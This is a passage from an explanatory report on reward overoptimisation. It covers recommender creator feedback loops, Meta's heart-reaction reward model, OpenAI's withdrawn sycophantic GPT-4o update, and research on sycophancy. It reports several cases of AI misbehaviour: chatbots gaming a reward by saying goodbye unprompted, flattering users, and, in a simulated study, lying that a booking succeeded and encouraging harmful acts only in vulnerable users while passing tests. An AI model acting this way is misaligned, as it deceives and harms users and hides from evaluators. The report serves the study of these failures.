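That restraint weakens over time because people keep making new videos. Creators can see which of their videos the platform recommends, and many depend on those recommendations for income, so they make more videos like them. The ranker then selects from a catalogue that its earlier recommendations have shaped.

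Suppose a ranker shows the best of four videos, and creators respond by making new videos just like the winners. Choosing the best of four from the new supply is then equivalent to choosing the best of sixteen from the original one. After five rounds, it is equivalent to choosing the best of 4^5, or 1,024, though the ranker never compares more than four videos at a time. The distance from the original supply grows from 0.64 after one round to 5.9 after five. Gao and colleagues give a similar explanation for why reinforcement learning moves further from the original policy than best-of-n does. Each reinforcement learning step starts from the policy the previous step produced, while best-of-n searches only around the original. Real creators copy imperfectly and have their own aims, which slows the process, but they also invent, so they can produce videos unlike any the predictor was trained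 on.

There is evidence that content producers adapt to engagement-based ranking in this way. *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (2022) cites two cases that followed Facebook's 2018 ranking change. The head of BuzzFeed complained that the feed was rewarding divisive material, and political messages in Poland became more negative. Both cases rest on the accounts of people affected, and neither involved a satisfaction predictor.

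In *CHASE*, Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), a separate group from the OpenAI researchers, used a simulation to study this under more controlled conditions. One language model ranked short sets of documents, such as product descriptions and news articles. A second model, playing the creators, rewrote about 29% of the lower-ranked documents in each of 20 rounds to share the features of the top ones. A third model judged quality. At the start, documents that resembled the top-ranked ones tended to be slightly better. By the end, this correlation had fallen in all six subject areas, by 0.07 on average. When the second model instead rewrote documents to share randomly chosen features, the correlation fell much less or not at all in the three areas tested.

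Average quality did not fall in several areas and rose in one, so the documents did not generally get worse, but the ranking features became a poorer guide to which ones were good. The simulated creators knew more about what the ranker rewarded than real creators do, and the ranker never learned from new data, as a real platform's ranker would.

Creators' adaptation can also benefit viewers. *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (2022) treats the recommender as shaping what producers make, and the direction of that influence depends on what the recommender rewards. In the economic model of *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026), a platform that matches viewers to their favourite subjects and ignores quality gives creators no reason to make an effort, so quality collapses. If the platform sets a minimum quality, capable creators do just enough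 to meet it. A good satisfaction predictor could raise standards in the same way, but if the predictor were flawed, creators would learn its flaws from seeing which videos did well, even if they knew nothing about the predictor itself.

### No published case in a recommender

No published research appears to document a platform overoptimising a satisfaction predictor. Overoptimisation would mean predicted satisfaction rose while viewers' actual survey answers got worse. YouTube's flat-earth example is a different failure, since the viewers really were satisfied.

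The effect may be mild because the predictor usually has limited weight, the items already exist, and platforms keep collecting new answers about whatever they currently show, as Wolf and colleagues did between rounds. Calibration is another safeguard. *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* (2025) grouped a recommender's satisfaction predictions by size and found that they matched the observed rates well. If 90% of viewers are satisfied whenever the model predicts 90%, then picking the videos with the highest predictions causes no winner's curse. However, such a check covers only the viewers who answered and the videos available at the time, so it is weak evidence about a catalogue that creators have since adapted to the predictor.

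The published tests could easily have missed the effect. Gao and colleagues found the peak by measuring the true score at each step as they increased the optimisation. A platform's A/B test typically compares one new setting with the old one, which can show an improvement without showing how close the setting is to the peak. Many tests also lack a good independent measure, and even Google's separate evaluation model was trained on survey answers.

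The effects may also be too small to detect. Cunningham and colleagues note that even significant ranking changes have typically moved broad measures, such as users' attitudes or well-being, by less than 0.05 standard deviations over six weeks. Companies also have little reason to publish an experiment that made their users less satisfied.

Ordinary A/B tests are especially poor at detecting the effects of creators' adaptation. Creators respond to the audience they get from the platform as a whole, so a new ranking shown to 1% of users hardly changes what they make. Both groups in the test also see the same creators' work, so the comparison cancels out any change in it. *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* used a design that divides items as well as users to measure how many new items became recommendable. A similar design could keep some creators' work under each ranking for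 long enough to see how they respond. Repeating the test with several weights on predicted satisfaction, and collecting new survey answers at each weight, would show whether a recommender has a peak like the one Gao and colleagues found, and which side of it the platform is on.

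## Meta AI: a reward model trained on users' heart reactions

Meta has tried learning from the people who made the requests, whereas OpenAI's raters judged responses to other people's requests. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta describe how they trained versions of the Meta AI chatbot to earn more heart emojis. Their method resembles a recommender's. They trained a model to predict, for any response, a reaction that few users leave, and combined the predictions with other objectives. However, a heart is more like a "like" on a video than a survey answer, because users leave it without being asked.

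### Choosing the heart

Users leave a heart by holding a finger on a response and picking the emoji. The researchers wanted a signal that was common enough to learn from, clearly positive or negative, and correlated with long-term satisfaction. They admit that choosing a signal often begins with "vibes". To check their choice of hearts, they tested whether new users' reactions on their first day predicted retention, defined as activity between 8 and 14 days later. Their logistic regression controlled for other first-day behaviour, such as how many prompts each person sent.

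| First-day signal | Change in the odds of retention per 10-point rise |
|---|---|
| Hearts | × 1.08 |
| Thumbs-up | × 1.05 |
| Thumbs-down | × 0.93 |

The odds are the probability of returning divided by the probability of not returning. If 30% of new users return, their odds are 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. Multiplying those odds by 1.08 gives 0.46, which corresponds to a 31.6% chance of returning.

This correlation may have little to do with the responses, since someone who already likes the chatbot will probably both leave hearts and come back. A 10-point rise is also enormous, since only about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages receive a heart. The most successful version of the chatbot raised that rate to 0.128%. If the regression measured hearts per response, the rise to 0.128% would increase retention only from 30% to about 30.005%, even if hearts caused people to return.

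Meta used retention to choose the signal but does not report whether training on it affected retention. An earlier paper, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), measured user retention in a 30-day A/B test that compared chatbots using each of three small reward models with one that had no reward model. One model predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another whether the user would accept the response without asking for a new one, and the third whether both would happen.

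### Training on rare positives

The researchers trained their reward model, called P[Love], on a million examples. Each contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest prompt, the response, and a label of 1 if the response received a heart or 0 if it did not. They started with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, Meta's language model, and trained it using the logistic loss for single ratings.

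At the natural rate, a million responses would include only about 1,000 hearts. The researchers therefore raised the share to 10%, or 100,000 hearts. Collecting that many at the natural rate would take about 100 million responses. King and Zeng (2001) explain in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* that this is efficient because, when an event is rare, another example of it provides more information than another example without it. They recommend keeping all the rare cases and a random sample of the rest, which in their field meant studying every war but only a fraction of the pairs of countries at peace.

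The drawback, as with the extra weight that Google gave to dissatisfied answers, is that the model learns the wrong base rate. In the training data, the odds of a heart are 1 to 9. In use, they are 1 to 999, which is 111 times lower. If *s* is the model's score and *p* the actual probability of a heart, the correction is

*p* / (1 − *p*) = (1/111) · *s* / (1 − *s*)

A score of 0.5 means odds of 1 in the training data, so the odds in use are 1/111 and *p* is 1/112, or about 0.9%. More than 99% of users would not leave a heart on such a response, but its chance of getting one is still nine times the average.

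| Score in training | Probability of a heart in use |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.9% |
| 0.9 | 7.5% |

This correction is exact only if the sampling changed only the share of responses with hearts. If Meta had mostly discarded responses without hearts from long conversations, for example, the model would have learned a false link between long conversations and hearts, and adjusting the odds would not remove it.

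Whether the correction matters depends on how a company uses the scores. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) explains that advertisers on Facebook pay for responses such as clicks. A click probability many times too high would therefore greatly overstate an advert's expected revenue. Choosing the best of several chatbot responses requires only their order, which the correction doesn't change. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) found that discarding common cases in other prediction tasks more than tripled the average error in the probabilities but barely affected the ranking. Meta's published averages for P[Love] are between 0.022 and 0.029, more than 20 times the rate of heart reactions in live use, so they are apparently uncorrected.

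### Single reactions instead of comparisons

P[Love] predicted fairly well which responses had received hearts. On 5,000 conversations from after the training period, its AUC was 0.85, meaning it scored a response with a heart above one without a heart 85% of the time. But the responses being compared came from different conversations. A user who has just written "thank you so much" may be likely to leave a heart whatever the chatbot says next, and identifying such users does not help the chatbot choose between two replies.

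The researchers tested this concern on a public set of comparisons from Anthropic. They kept one response from each pair at random, labelled it 1 if the rater had chosen it and 0 otherwise, and trained a reward model on these single examples. This model was only 3% less accurate at picking the better of two responses than one trained on the full pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, and the gap became marginal with more than 100,000 examples. A model can therefore learn to compare responses from single labels, but the labels in this test were much cleaner than hearts because every 0 marked a response that a rater had read and rejected.

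A missing heart usually doesn't mean that the user disliked the response. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) separates whether a user liked a response from whether the user reacted to it, since a heart requires both. Suppose users like 60% of ordinary answers and 60% of farewells. If they leave a heart on one in 600 of the answers they like, but on one in 300 of the farewells they like, the heart rates will be 0.1% and 0.2%. A perfect predictor of hearts would then score farewells twice as high, even though users like both equally often.

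### Forecasting the live heart rate

Before training a chatbot on P[Love], the researchers checked whether P[Love] scores could predict how changes to the chatbot would affect the rate of heart reactions. They took ten earlier versions, none directly optimised for hearts, and had each answer the same 10,000 prompts. Across the ten versions, the average P[Love] score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of heart reactions that Meta had observed when testing each version on users.

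This correlation is much higher than the 0.2 that one platform reported between its survey predictions and people's answers, but the two figures measure different things. The platform predicted individual answers, which depend on mood and chance, whereas averaging over 10,000 prompts removes most of that noise. The correlation is also imprecise because it comes from only ten versions. The usual 95% interval for a correlation of 0.95 among ten points is about 0.80 to 0.99.

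The researchers conclude that Meta could use P[Love] to block releases that would lower the rate of heart reactions, alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. They found similarly high correlations for several other signals, but warn that slow ones such as retention are much harder to model.

A fixed set of prompts also misses one way the rate of heart reactions can rise. According to *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026), a model can improve on a metric without answering any given prompt better, if it leads users to send prompts on which it already does well. A warmer chatbot might attract more conversations about relationships, where hearts are common, and this shift would raise the live rate without affecting scores on the fixed prompts.

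### Three versions of the chatbot

The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three used a helpfulness reward model, weighted 0.7, and a safety reward model, weighted 0.3, both trained on comparisons by expert annotators. The versions differed only in the weight on P[Love], which was zero in the baseline version, 0.1 in the moderate version and 0.3 in the aggressive one (less than a quarter of the total). Each reward model had its own prompts, and those for P[Love] came from real conversations. For each prompt, the chatbot wrote four responses, and training made the highest-scoring one more likely. Training ran for about 10,000 steps, with a KL penalty.

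Meta tested the three versions on users assigned at random, with at least a million prompts for each version. The other figures come from tests before release:

| Version | Live heart rate | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 14.9% |
| Moderate | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 13.8% |
| Aggressive | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 14.6% |

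The moderate version received about 1,097 hearts per million prompts and the aggressive version about 1,280, compared with 1,000 for the baseline. The researchers' 95% intervals for the gain run from 0.7% to 18.7% for the moderate version and from 18.7% to 37.4% for the aggressive one. These intervals treat every prompt as independent, but one user can leave many hearts, so the real uncertainty is larger. The aggressive version's gain is probably real, but the moderate version's could be due to chance.

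The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but its responses hardly changed in length. The researchers had checked beforehand that P[Love] was only weakly correlated with length.

The researchers describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%. Those percentages mean little because scores learned from comparisons have no fixed zero point, but the differences between scores are more informative. The aggressive version scored 0.25 below the baseline, and σ(0.25) is 0.56, so the helpfulness model predicts that annotators would prefer a typical baseline response about 56% of the time. For the moderate version, the figure is about 52%.

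The researchers attribute these losses to a limited optimisation budget, since training for hearts leaves less for helpfulness. They don't give the starting model's helpfulness score, so it is unclear whether training on hearts made the chatbot less helpful than before or only slowed its improvement.

Safety violations rose by 1.4 percentage points in the moderate version and 1.3 in the aggressive one. Because the increases were nearly the same, the results don't show that safety worsens steadily as the weight on hearts rises. The paper reports no margins of error, so the increase might be noise. Still, according to the paper's introduction, training on hearts raised the heart rate "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", and the aggressive version's results fit that description poorly.

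### Learning to say goodbye

The researchers found that the chatbot had begun to end conversations for no reason. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% in the baseline to 2.0% in the moderate version and 2.8% in the aggressive one. Both versions trained on hearts also ended their responses with follow-up questions, such as "How can I help you further?", about half as often as the baseline.

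In one example, a user greets the chatbot during a conversation, and the baseline asks how the user is and whether it can help. The version trained on hearts replies that it was nice chatting and wishes the user a wonderful day. In another example, a user types gibberish several times, and the aggressive version says goodbye every time. Such repetition was most common when the prompt was unclear.

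The training data explains this behaviour. People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one, so P[Love] learned to associate farewells with hearts. But farewells receive hearts partly because the user has what they came for and is about to leave, and saying goodbye earlier does not create that situation.

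Farewells probably account for little of the 28% gain. If messages containing "bye" earn twice as many hearts, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase the overall heart rate by only about 2%. The change in tone is the obvious candidate for most of the gain. The increase in "bye" was easy to notice because the word is easy to count. The researchers warn that they have no reliable way to find subtler changes, since users define this reward and the developers do not know exactly what it contains.

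The paper lists visible reward hacking only for the aggressive version, because the moderate one did not repeat its farewells. But the moderate version still said "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline, and more than 60% of the total increase had already occurred at a P[Love] weight of 0.1.

### Refusals and false statements

P[Love] sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals. Someone who asks for help with something dangerous rarely gives the chatbot a heart for declining. The researchers tried removing these conversations from the training data with a simple safety classifier, but this helped only slightly, so they kept the data and relied on the safety reward model to counter the bias. In general, they found that hearts and safety were negatively correlated.

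The model was also poor at distinguishing true statements from false ones. Users leave hearts on factual answers only when they believe the answers are correct. If a chatbot confidently gives the wrong opening hours for a museum, the user may leave a heart before discovering the mistake. Even a perfect predictor of hearts would give that answer a high score. The researchers concluded that P[Love] was likely to be useful only for improving tone or style.

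### What a good forecast guarantees

P[Love] seems to have remained a reasonable predictor of hearts after the researchers optimised against it. Its average score rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, compared with live gains in hearts of 9.7% and 28%. Both forecasts were too high but within the margins of error, though the comparison is rough because uncorrected scores are not exactly proportional to heart rates. In the overoptimisation experiments described earlier, the proxy's score kept rising while the gold score fell. Here the chatbot did earn more hearts, and the main problem was using hearts as the measure.

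The correlation of 0.95 could not have revealed that fault, because it measures how well P[Love] predicts hearts, not whether hearts indicate a good response. A release check based on P[Love] alone would have favoured the aggressive version, which was the least helpful of the three.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows how a sensible proxy can fail in this way. It defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true goal on the behaviour of some starting policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the policy worse at the true goal than it was at the start. In the paper's traffic simulator, higher average speeds go with shorter journeys as long as the cars drive roughly as people do, but a policy trained to maximise average speed made journeys longer. Hearts and helpfulness were also positively correlated in Meta's experiments, but the versions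 that gave hearts more weight were less helpful.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that penalizing movement away from the starting policy can guarantee some improvement in the true goal, and that a stronger correlation allows a weaker penalty. Meta's 0.95 cannot be used in their theorem, because the theorem is about the correlation between the proxy and the true goal across individual actions. Meta measured the correlation between predicted and actual hearts across the averages of ten chatbots.

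An average can also hide harm to a minority of users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable. Simulated users may be easier to manipulate than real ones. But if a model did manipulate a small minority of real users, the rate of heart reactions averaged over a million prompts would not reveal it, and might even rise as a result.

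### A constraint on helpfulness, and Meta's later chatbots

As a remedy, Han and colleagues propose optimising for hearts only among responses that the helpfulness model scores highly. In their own training, however, P[Love] alone determined the best response to its prompts, and the helpfulness model was used only for other prompts. A cheerful goodbye to a confused user could therefore be selected without any check on whether it helped.

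Suppose a user types "ok so" and the chatbot writes three possible replies:

| Reply | P[Love] score | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Says goodbye warmly | 0.09 | 0.2 |
| Cheerfully asks what the user has in mind | 0.04 | 1.4 |
| Asks for clarification in a neutral tone | 0.02 | 1.5 |

Ranking by P[Love] alone would select the goodbye. Requiring a helpfulness score of at least 1.0 would rule out the goodbye and select the cheerful question. If the user had written "thanks, good night" instead, the goodbye should score high on helpfulness and meet the minimum.

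Han and colleagues did not test this constraint. It should prevent obviously unhelpful farewells, but it won't block factual errors that the helpfulness model fails to detect. The chatbot would also still learn to prefer whichever acceptable response is most likely to earn a heart, so its tone might change just as much.

Meta took a more cautious approach with the characters that users can chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the underlying model, developed explicitly to increase engagement. The researchers tried predicting hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down, written feedback and whether the user would continue the conversation, but concluded that none of these predictors was suitable as a direct reward for reinforcement learning.

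Some of the reasons match the earlier experience with hearts. Users tended to leave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries and flattery are common. They often left a useful clarifying question unrated and rewarded the final answer, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions. The share of positive reactions also varied so much between uses, such as romantic role-play and making images, that a predictor could do well by identifying the use, regardless of the response's quality.

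Meta therefore made annotators' comparisons the main reward. It kept predictions of thumbs-up and continued conversation as extra scores for selecting example responses to train on. These two signals can conflict, since a farewell may get a thumbs-up but makes the user less likely to continue.

Relying on annotators did not prevent overoptimisation. When Meta compared the twelfth version with its predecessor on user prompts, the reward model scored the new version higher 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50–65%. On internal testing prompts, it scored the new version higher only 43.7% of the time. In a seven-day A/B test, engagement per active user fell 2.9%, and the share of users who engaged hardly changed. The new version also used far more emojis. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had optimised too hard against the reward model. They now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat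 anything above 65% as a warning.

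## ChatGPT: the thumbs-up signal and the withdrawn update of April 2025

Meta tested its chatbots trained on heart reactions on a limited group of users. In April 2025, OpenAI released a model trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the default in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. It withdrew the model within days because it was sycophantic, meaning it tended to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI published a short note about the episode on 29 April, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a longer account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). According to the second, the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

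OpenAI began releasing the model, an update to GPT-4o, on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, after watching early use and feedback, the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

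### A new reward among several changes

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. To make an update, staff test many small changes to training separately, combine them in a single model and evaluate the result. The last stage of training is reinforcement learning, with rewards from several sources that cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for its models, and whether users like it.

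The April update combined changes intended to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and more recent data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI described such ratings in its first post as a regular part of its training, so what was new may have been giving them their own reward. OpenAI did not explain in either post how it turned ratings into a reward. During reinforcement learning, the model writes new responses that no user has rated, so OpenAI presumably needed a model to predict the ratings, as Meta did for hearts.

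Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". It does not say what that signal was. It adds that user ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, probably amplified the shift. Memory sometimes made sycophancy worse too, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

A small calculation shows how two changes can be harmless separately but harmful together. Suppose a user shares a weak business plan, and the model could write a candid reply or a flattering one. The primary reward scores the candid reply 0.5 higher. Predicted thumbs ratings score the flattering reply 1.0 higher, and so does a second new signal. With invented weights that add up to 1, the results are:

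| Reward | Candid reply's lead |
|---|---|
| Primary signal alone | 0.5 |
| 80% primary, 20% thumbs | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 |
| 80% primary, 20% second signal | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 |
| 60% primary, 20% thumbs, 20% second signal | 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 |

Engineers who tested either new signal alone would see the candid reply win. With both, training favours flattery.

OpenAI has not published its reward weights, and the other changes may not have involved rewards. The company called its explanation an early assessment and reported no test of the same model without the thumbs reward. Meta could trace its chatbot's farewells to hearts because the chatbot's three versions differed only in the weight on hearts. OpenAI's posts suggest that user feedback probably contributed, but they don't show how much.

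### Why the checks did not stop it

OpenAI checked the model in four ways before releasing it:

| Check | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | mathematics, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | generally good |
| Safety evaluations | mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus subjects such as suicide and health | no test of sycophancy |
| Expert testers | how the model felt in conversation | some found it slightly off |
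| A/B test | thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | users seemed to like it |

OpenAI's published rules already discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. According to OpenAI, the expert testers did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style.

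The A/B test was a poor substitute for the missing evaluation because it partly measured what training had rewarded. A separate satisfaction predictor, like the one Google used to measure its recommender, would not have solved this, because users did like the model and there was no prediction error to correct. If people like being agreed with, side-by-side preferences and usage can mislead in the same way.

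The length of the test may also have mattered. In its first post, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Praise that pleases someone on the first day may irritate them by the tenth, or encourage a decision they regret after the test has ended.

The model's test results were good, but a few testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, and admitted a week later that this "was the wrong call".

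### The version called HH

For the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. Engineers had produced many candidates for the April update, and the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety went into A/B tests. Four employees said that users preferred the responses of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

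A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had told colleagues that HH felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in extravagant language. According to three employees, the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI's post says that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the Slack discussion never became a formal test result, but the employees describe a clearer warning than the post does.

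OpenAI's post mentions "usage patterns" in the A/B test, while the employees more specifically describe daily return. The newspaper reports that daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure by April 2025. OpenAI later wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people did what they came to do. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Retention is an ambiguous sign, as it was on Meta's video feeds, because people may return for flattery as well as for help.

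ChatGPT's most vocal users complained about HH as soon as OpenAI released it. One user mockingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, and the chatbot replied that the idea "has potential". These complaints, like thumbs ratings, came from people who chose to give them, so neither necessarily represents the views of ChatGPT's users as a whole.

OpenAI replaced HH with GG, a version from late March. But Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. OpenAI kept GG because reverting to an earlier version would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. If the additional thumbs reward was new in April, it cannot explain GG's sycophancy. The newspaper says that OpenAI's teams identified "the culprit" as the excessive weight they had given to exchanges users liked, but GG's behaviour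 fits better with OpenAI's own account, which gives several causes. The newspaper also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, over a period much longer than the few days when HH was available.

### Do people reward sycophancy?

Before the update, researchers had found a preference for agreement in human ratings. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 comparisons from a public dataset that Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. They had GPT-4 compare each pair of responses on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, then fitted a logistic regression to predict the raters' choices. The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

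Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the best predictors of which response raters preferred. The effect was modest, since no feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful responses, other things being equal.

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues tested 266 common misconceptions, each stated by a user who asked for a comment. They compared a persuasive response that agreed with the user, a bare correction, and a correction that explained the error. The reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant from 2023, scored the agreeing response above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing response, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing response still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers also tended to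 prefer the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. These workers had no internet access and did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so the experiment shows how well outsiders recognise a persuasive falsehood, and people who already believe it may be harder to convince.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how people respond to advice about their own behaviour. They first found that 11 language models, including GPT-4o, affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did when answering similar requests for advice. When given 2,000 Reddit forum posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

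They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes, in each of which Reddit users had blamed the person they were playing. They read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's actions. The first experiment also varied how warm and human the reply sounded, and the second whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers had set the chatbot to be either sycophantic or critical. The table gives the effect of sycophancy in points on seven-point scales:

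| Measure | Imagined, style varied (804 people) | Imagined, source varied (801) | Real conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

All these effects were statistically significant. Participants also trusted the sycophantic replies more, and many called them "objective" or "fair". The effects were smaller in the live chats, which are closest to ordinary use, but in the same direction. If these replies had come with a thumbs-up button, participants would probably have clicked it more often for the version that made them less willing to apologise.

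Every participant in the experiments saw either approval or disapproval, because the researchers found that people often took supposedly neutral replies as approval. This limits what the results imply for training. Some of the preference may be a dislike of criticism, and a tactful reply that raised the other person's point of view might have scored nearly as well as flattery. Participants also only predicted whether they would return. The employees' account of HH concerns actual return visits, but HH differed from the other versions in more ways than sycophancy.

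*Characterizing the spiral*, a review of research on AI-associated delusions, cites a study by Moore and colleagues in which chatbots' endorsement of users' delusions correlated with longer conversations. The correlation does not show that endorsements prolong conversations, since people with strong delusions may both talk for longer and draw more endorsements. Still, a company that measured success by conversation length would count such exchanges in the model's favour.

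### From a slight preference to a habit

Optimisation can enlarge even a six-point advantage in raters' choices. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) showed in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that whether training makes a model more agreeable depends on the covariance, across the starting model's responses, between endorsing the user's belief and earning a high reward. As a first approximation, agreement increases if responses that endorse the belief have a higher average reward than those that don't.

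The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, given earlier for InstructGPT, shows how large the increase can be. Suppose a user is mistaken, and the starting model agrees with them 20% of the time. Suppose too that every agreeing response scores 0.24 higher than every other response. That gap corresponds to a 56% chance of winning a comparison, since σ(0.24) is 0.56. Full training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.24/β), where β is the strength of the penalty:

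| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of responses that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.27 | 24% |
| 0.1 | 11 | 73% |
| 0.02 | 163,000 | over 99.9% |

The last row uses OpenAI's setting for InstructGPT. Real rewards are more complicated, because a reward model that favours agreement may also favour truth, and the two conflict when the user is mistaken. If truthfulness adds more than 0.24 to the reward for responses that correct the user, the same calculation shows the model becoming less sycophantic.

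This may explain why Sharma and colleagues got mixed results when they optimised against Claude 2's reward model. Best-of-n sampling with up to 32 responses made the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, it became more likely to repeat mistakes and to praise work the user said they liked. Some sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began.

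Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models, saved at different stages of training, to find where sycophancy begins (*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*). Models that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped an answer when the user objected, but every version with further training did. When the objection named an alternative, most of these later versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. The further training includes imitating example answers as well as optimising for preferences, so human ratings may not be the only cause.

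Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of responses that endorse the user's belief. They derive the penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible. In the example above, it would be 0.24. A developer would need to detect endorsement reliably and avoid discouraging the model from agreeing with users who are right.

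### Manipulating the users who reward it

Harm aimed at a few people is harder to notice than general flattery, which is visible to many users, as the complaints about HH showed. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), the study of simulated users mentioned earlier, used 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models as the chatbots. A second language model played the users and rated the responses, and the researchers repeatedly trained the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated conversations. Their training method learns from single responses labelled good or bad, which is the form thumbs ratings take.

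In one task, the chatbot tried to book a ticket for the user, but the booking tool returned an error the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when the chatbot reported the error. After training, it told them that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip. In another task, users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as using drugs, and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. It learned to encourage them within a few rounds, despite its earlier safety training.

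The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the second task vulnerable in this way. The other 98% rewarded sound advice. Each conversation included background on the user, which for vulnerable users might suggest that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in the vulnerable users and gave the others appropriate advice. It also learned to do this when the background did not reveal that the vulnerable users were gullible, as long as something else distinguished them from the rest.

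A hypothetical example shows why a small minority is enough. Suppose vulnerable users approve of encouragement 90% of the time and sound advice 20% of the time, while other users approve of encouragement 10% of the time and sound advice 80%.

| Policy | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Encourage everyone | 11.6% |
| Give everyone sound advice | 78.8% |
| Encourage only the vulnerable 2% | 80.2% |

Targeting raises average approval by only 1.4 percentage points, but it still gives the highest reward. It is possible only if the model can distinguish the two groups, and a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations has plenty of information for doing so. Hired raters are usually harder to target because the model has no information about who will judge its response.

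Public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which did not contain the cues that triggered the trained model's behaviour, also failed to reveal the problem. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original. Mixing in ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to prevent the harmful encouragement but improved the test scores. Using another AI model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better in some tasks. In the booking task, however, it stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings but not from steering users away from booking, which the filter was less able to recognise.

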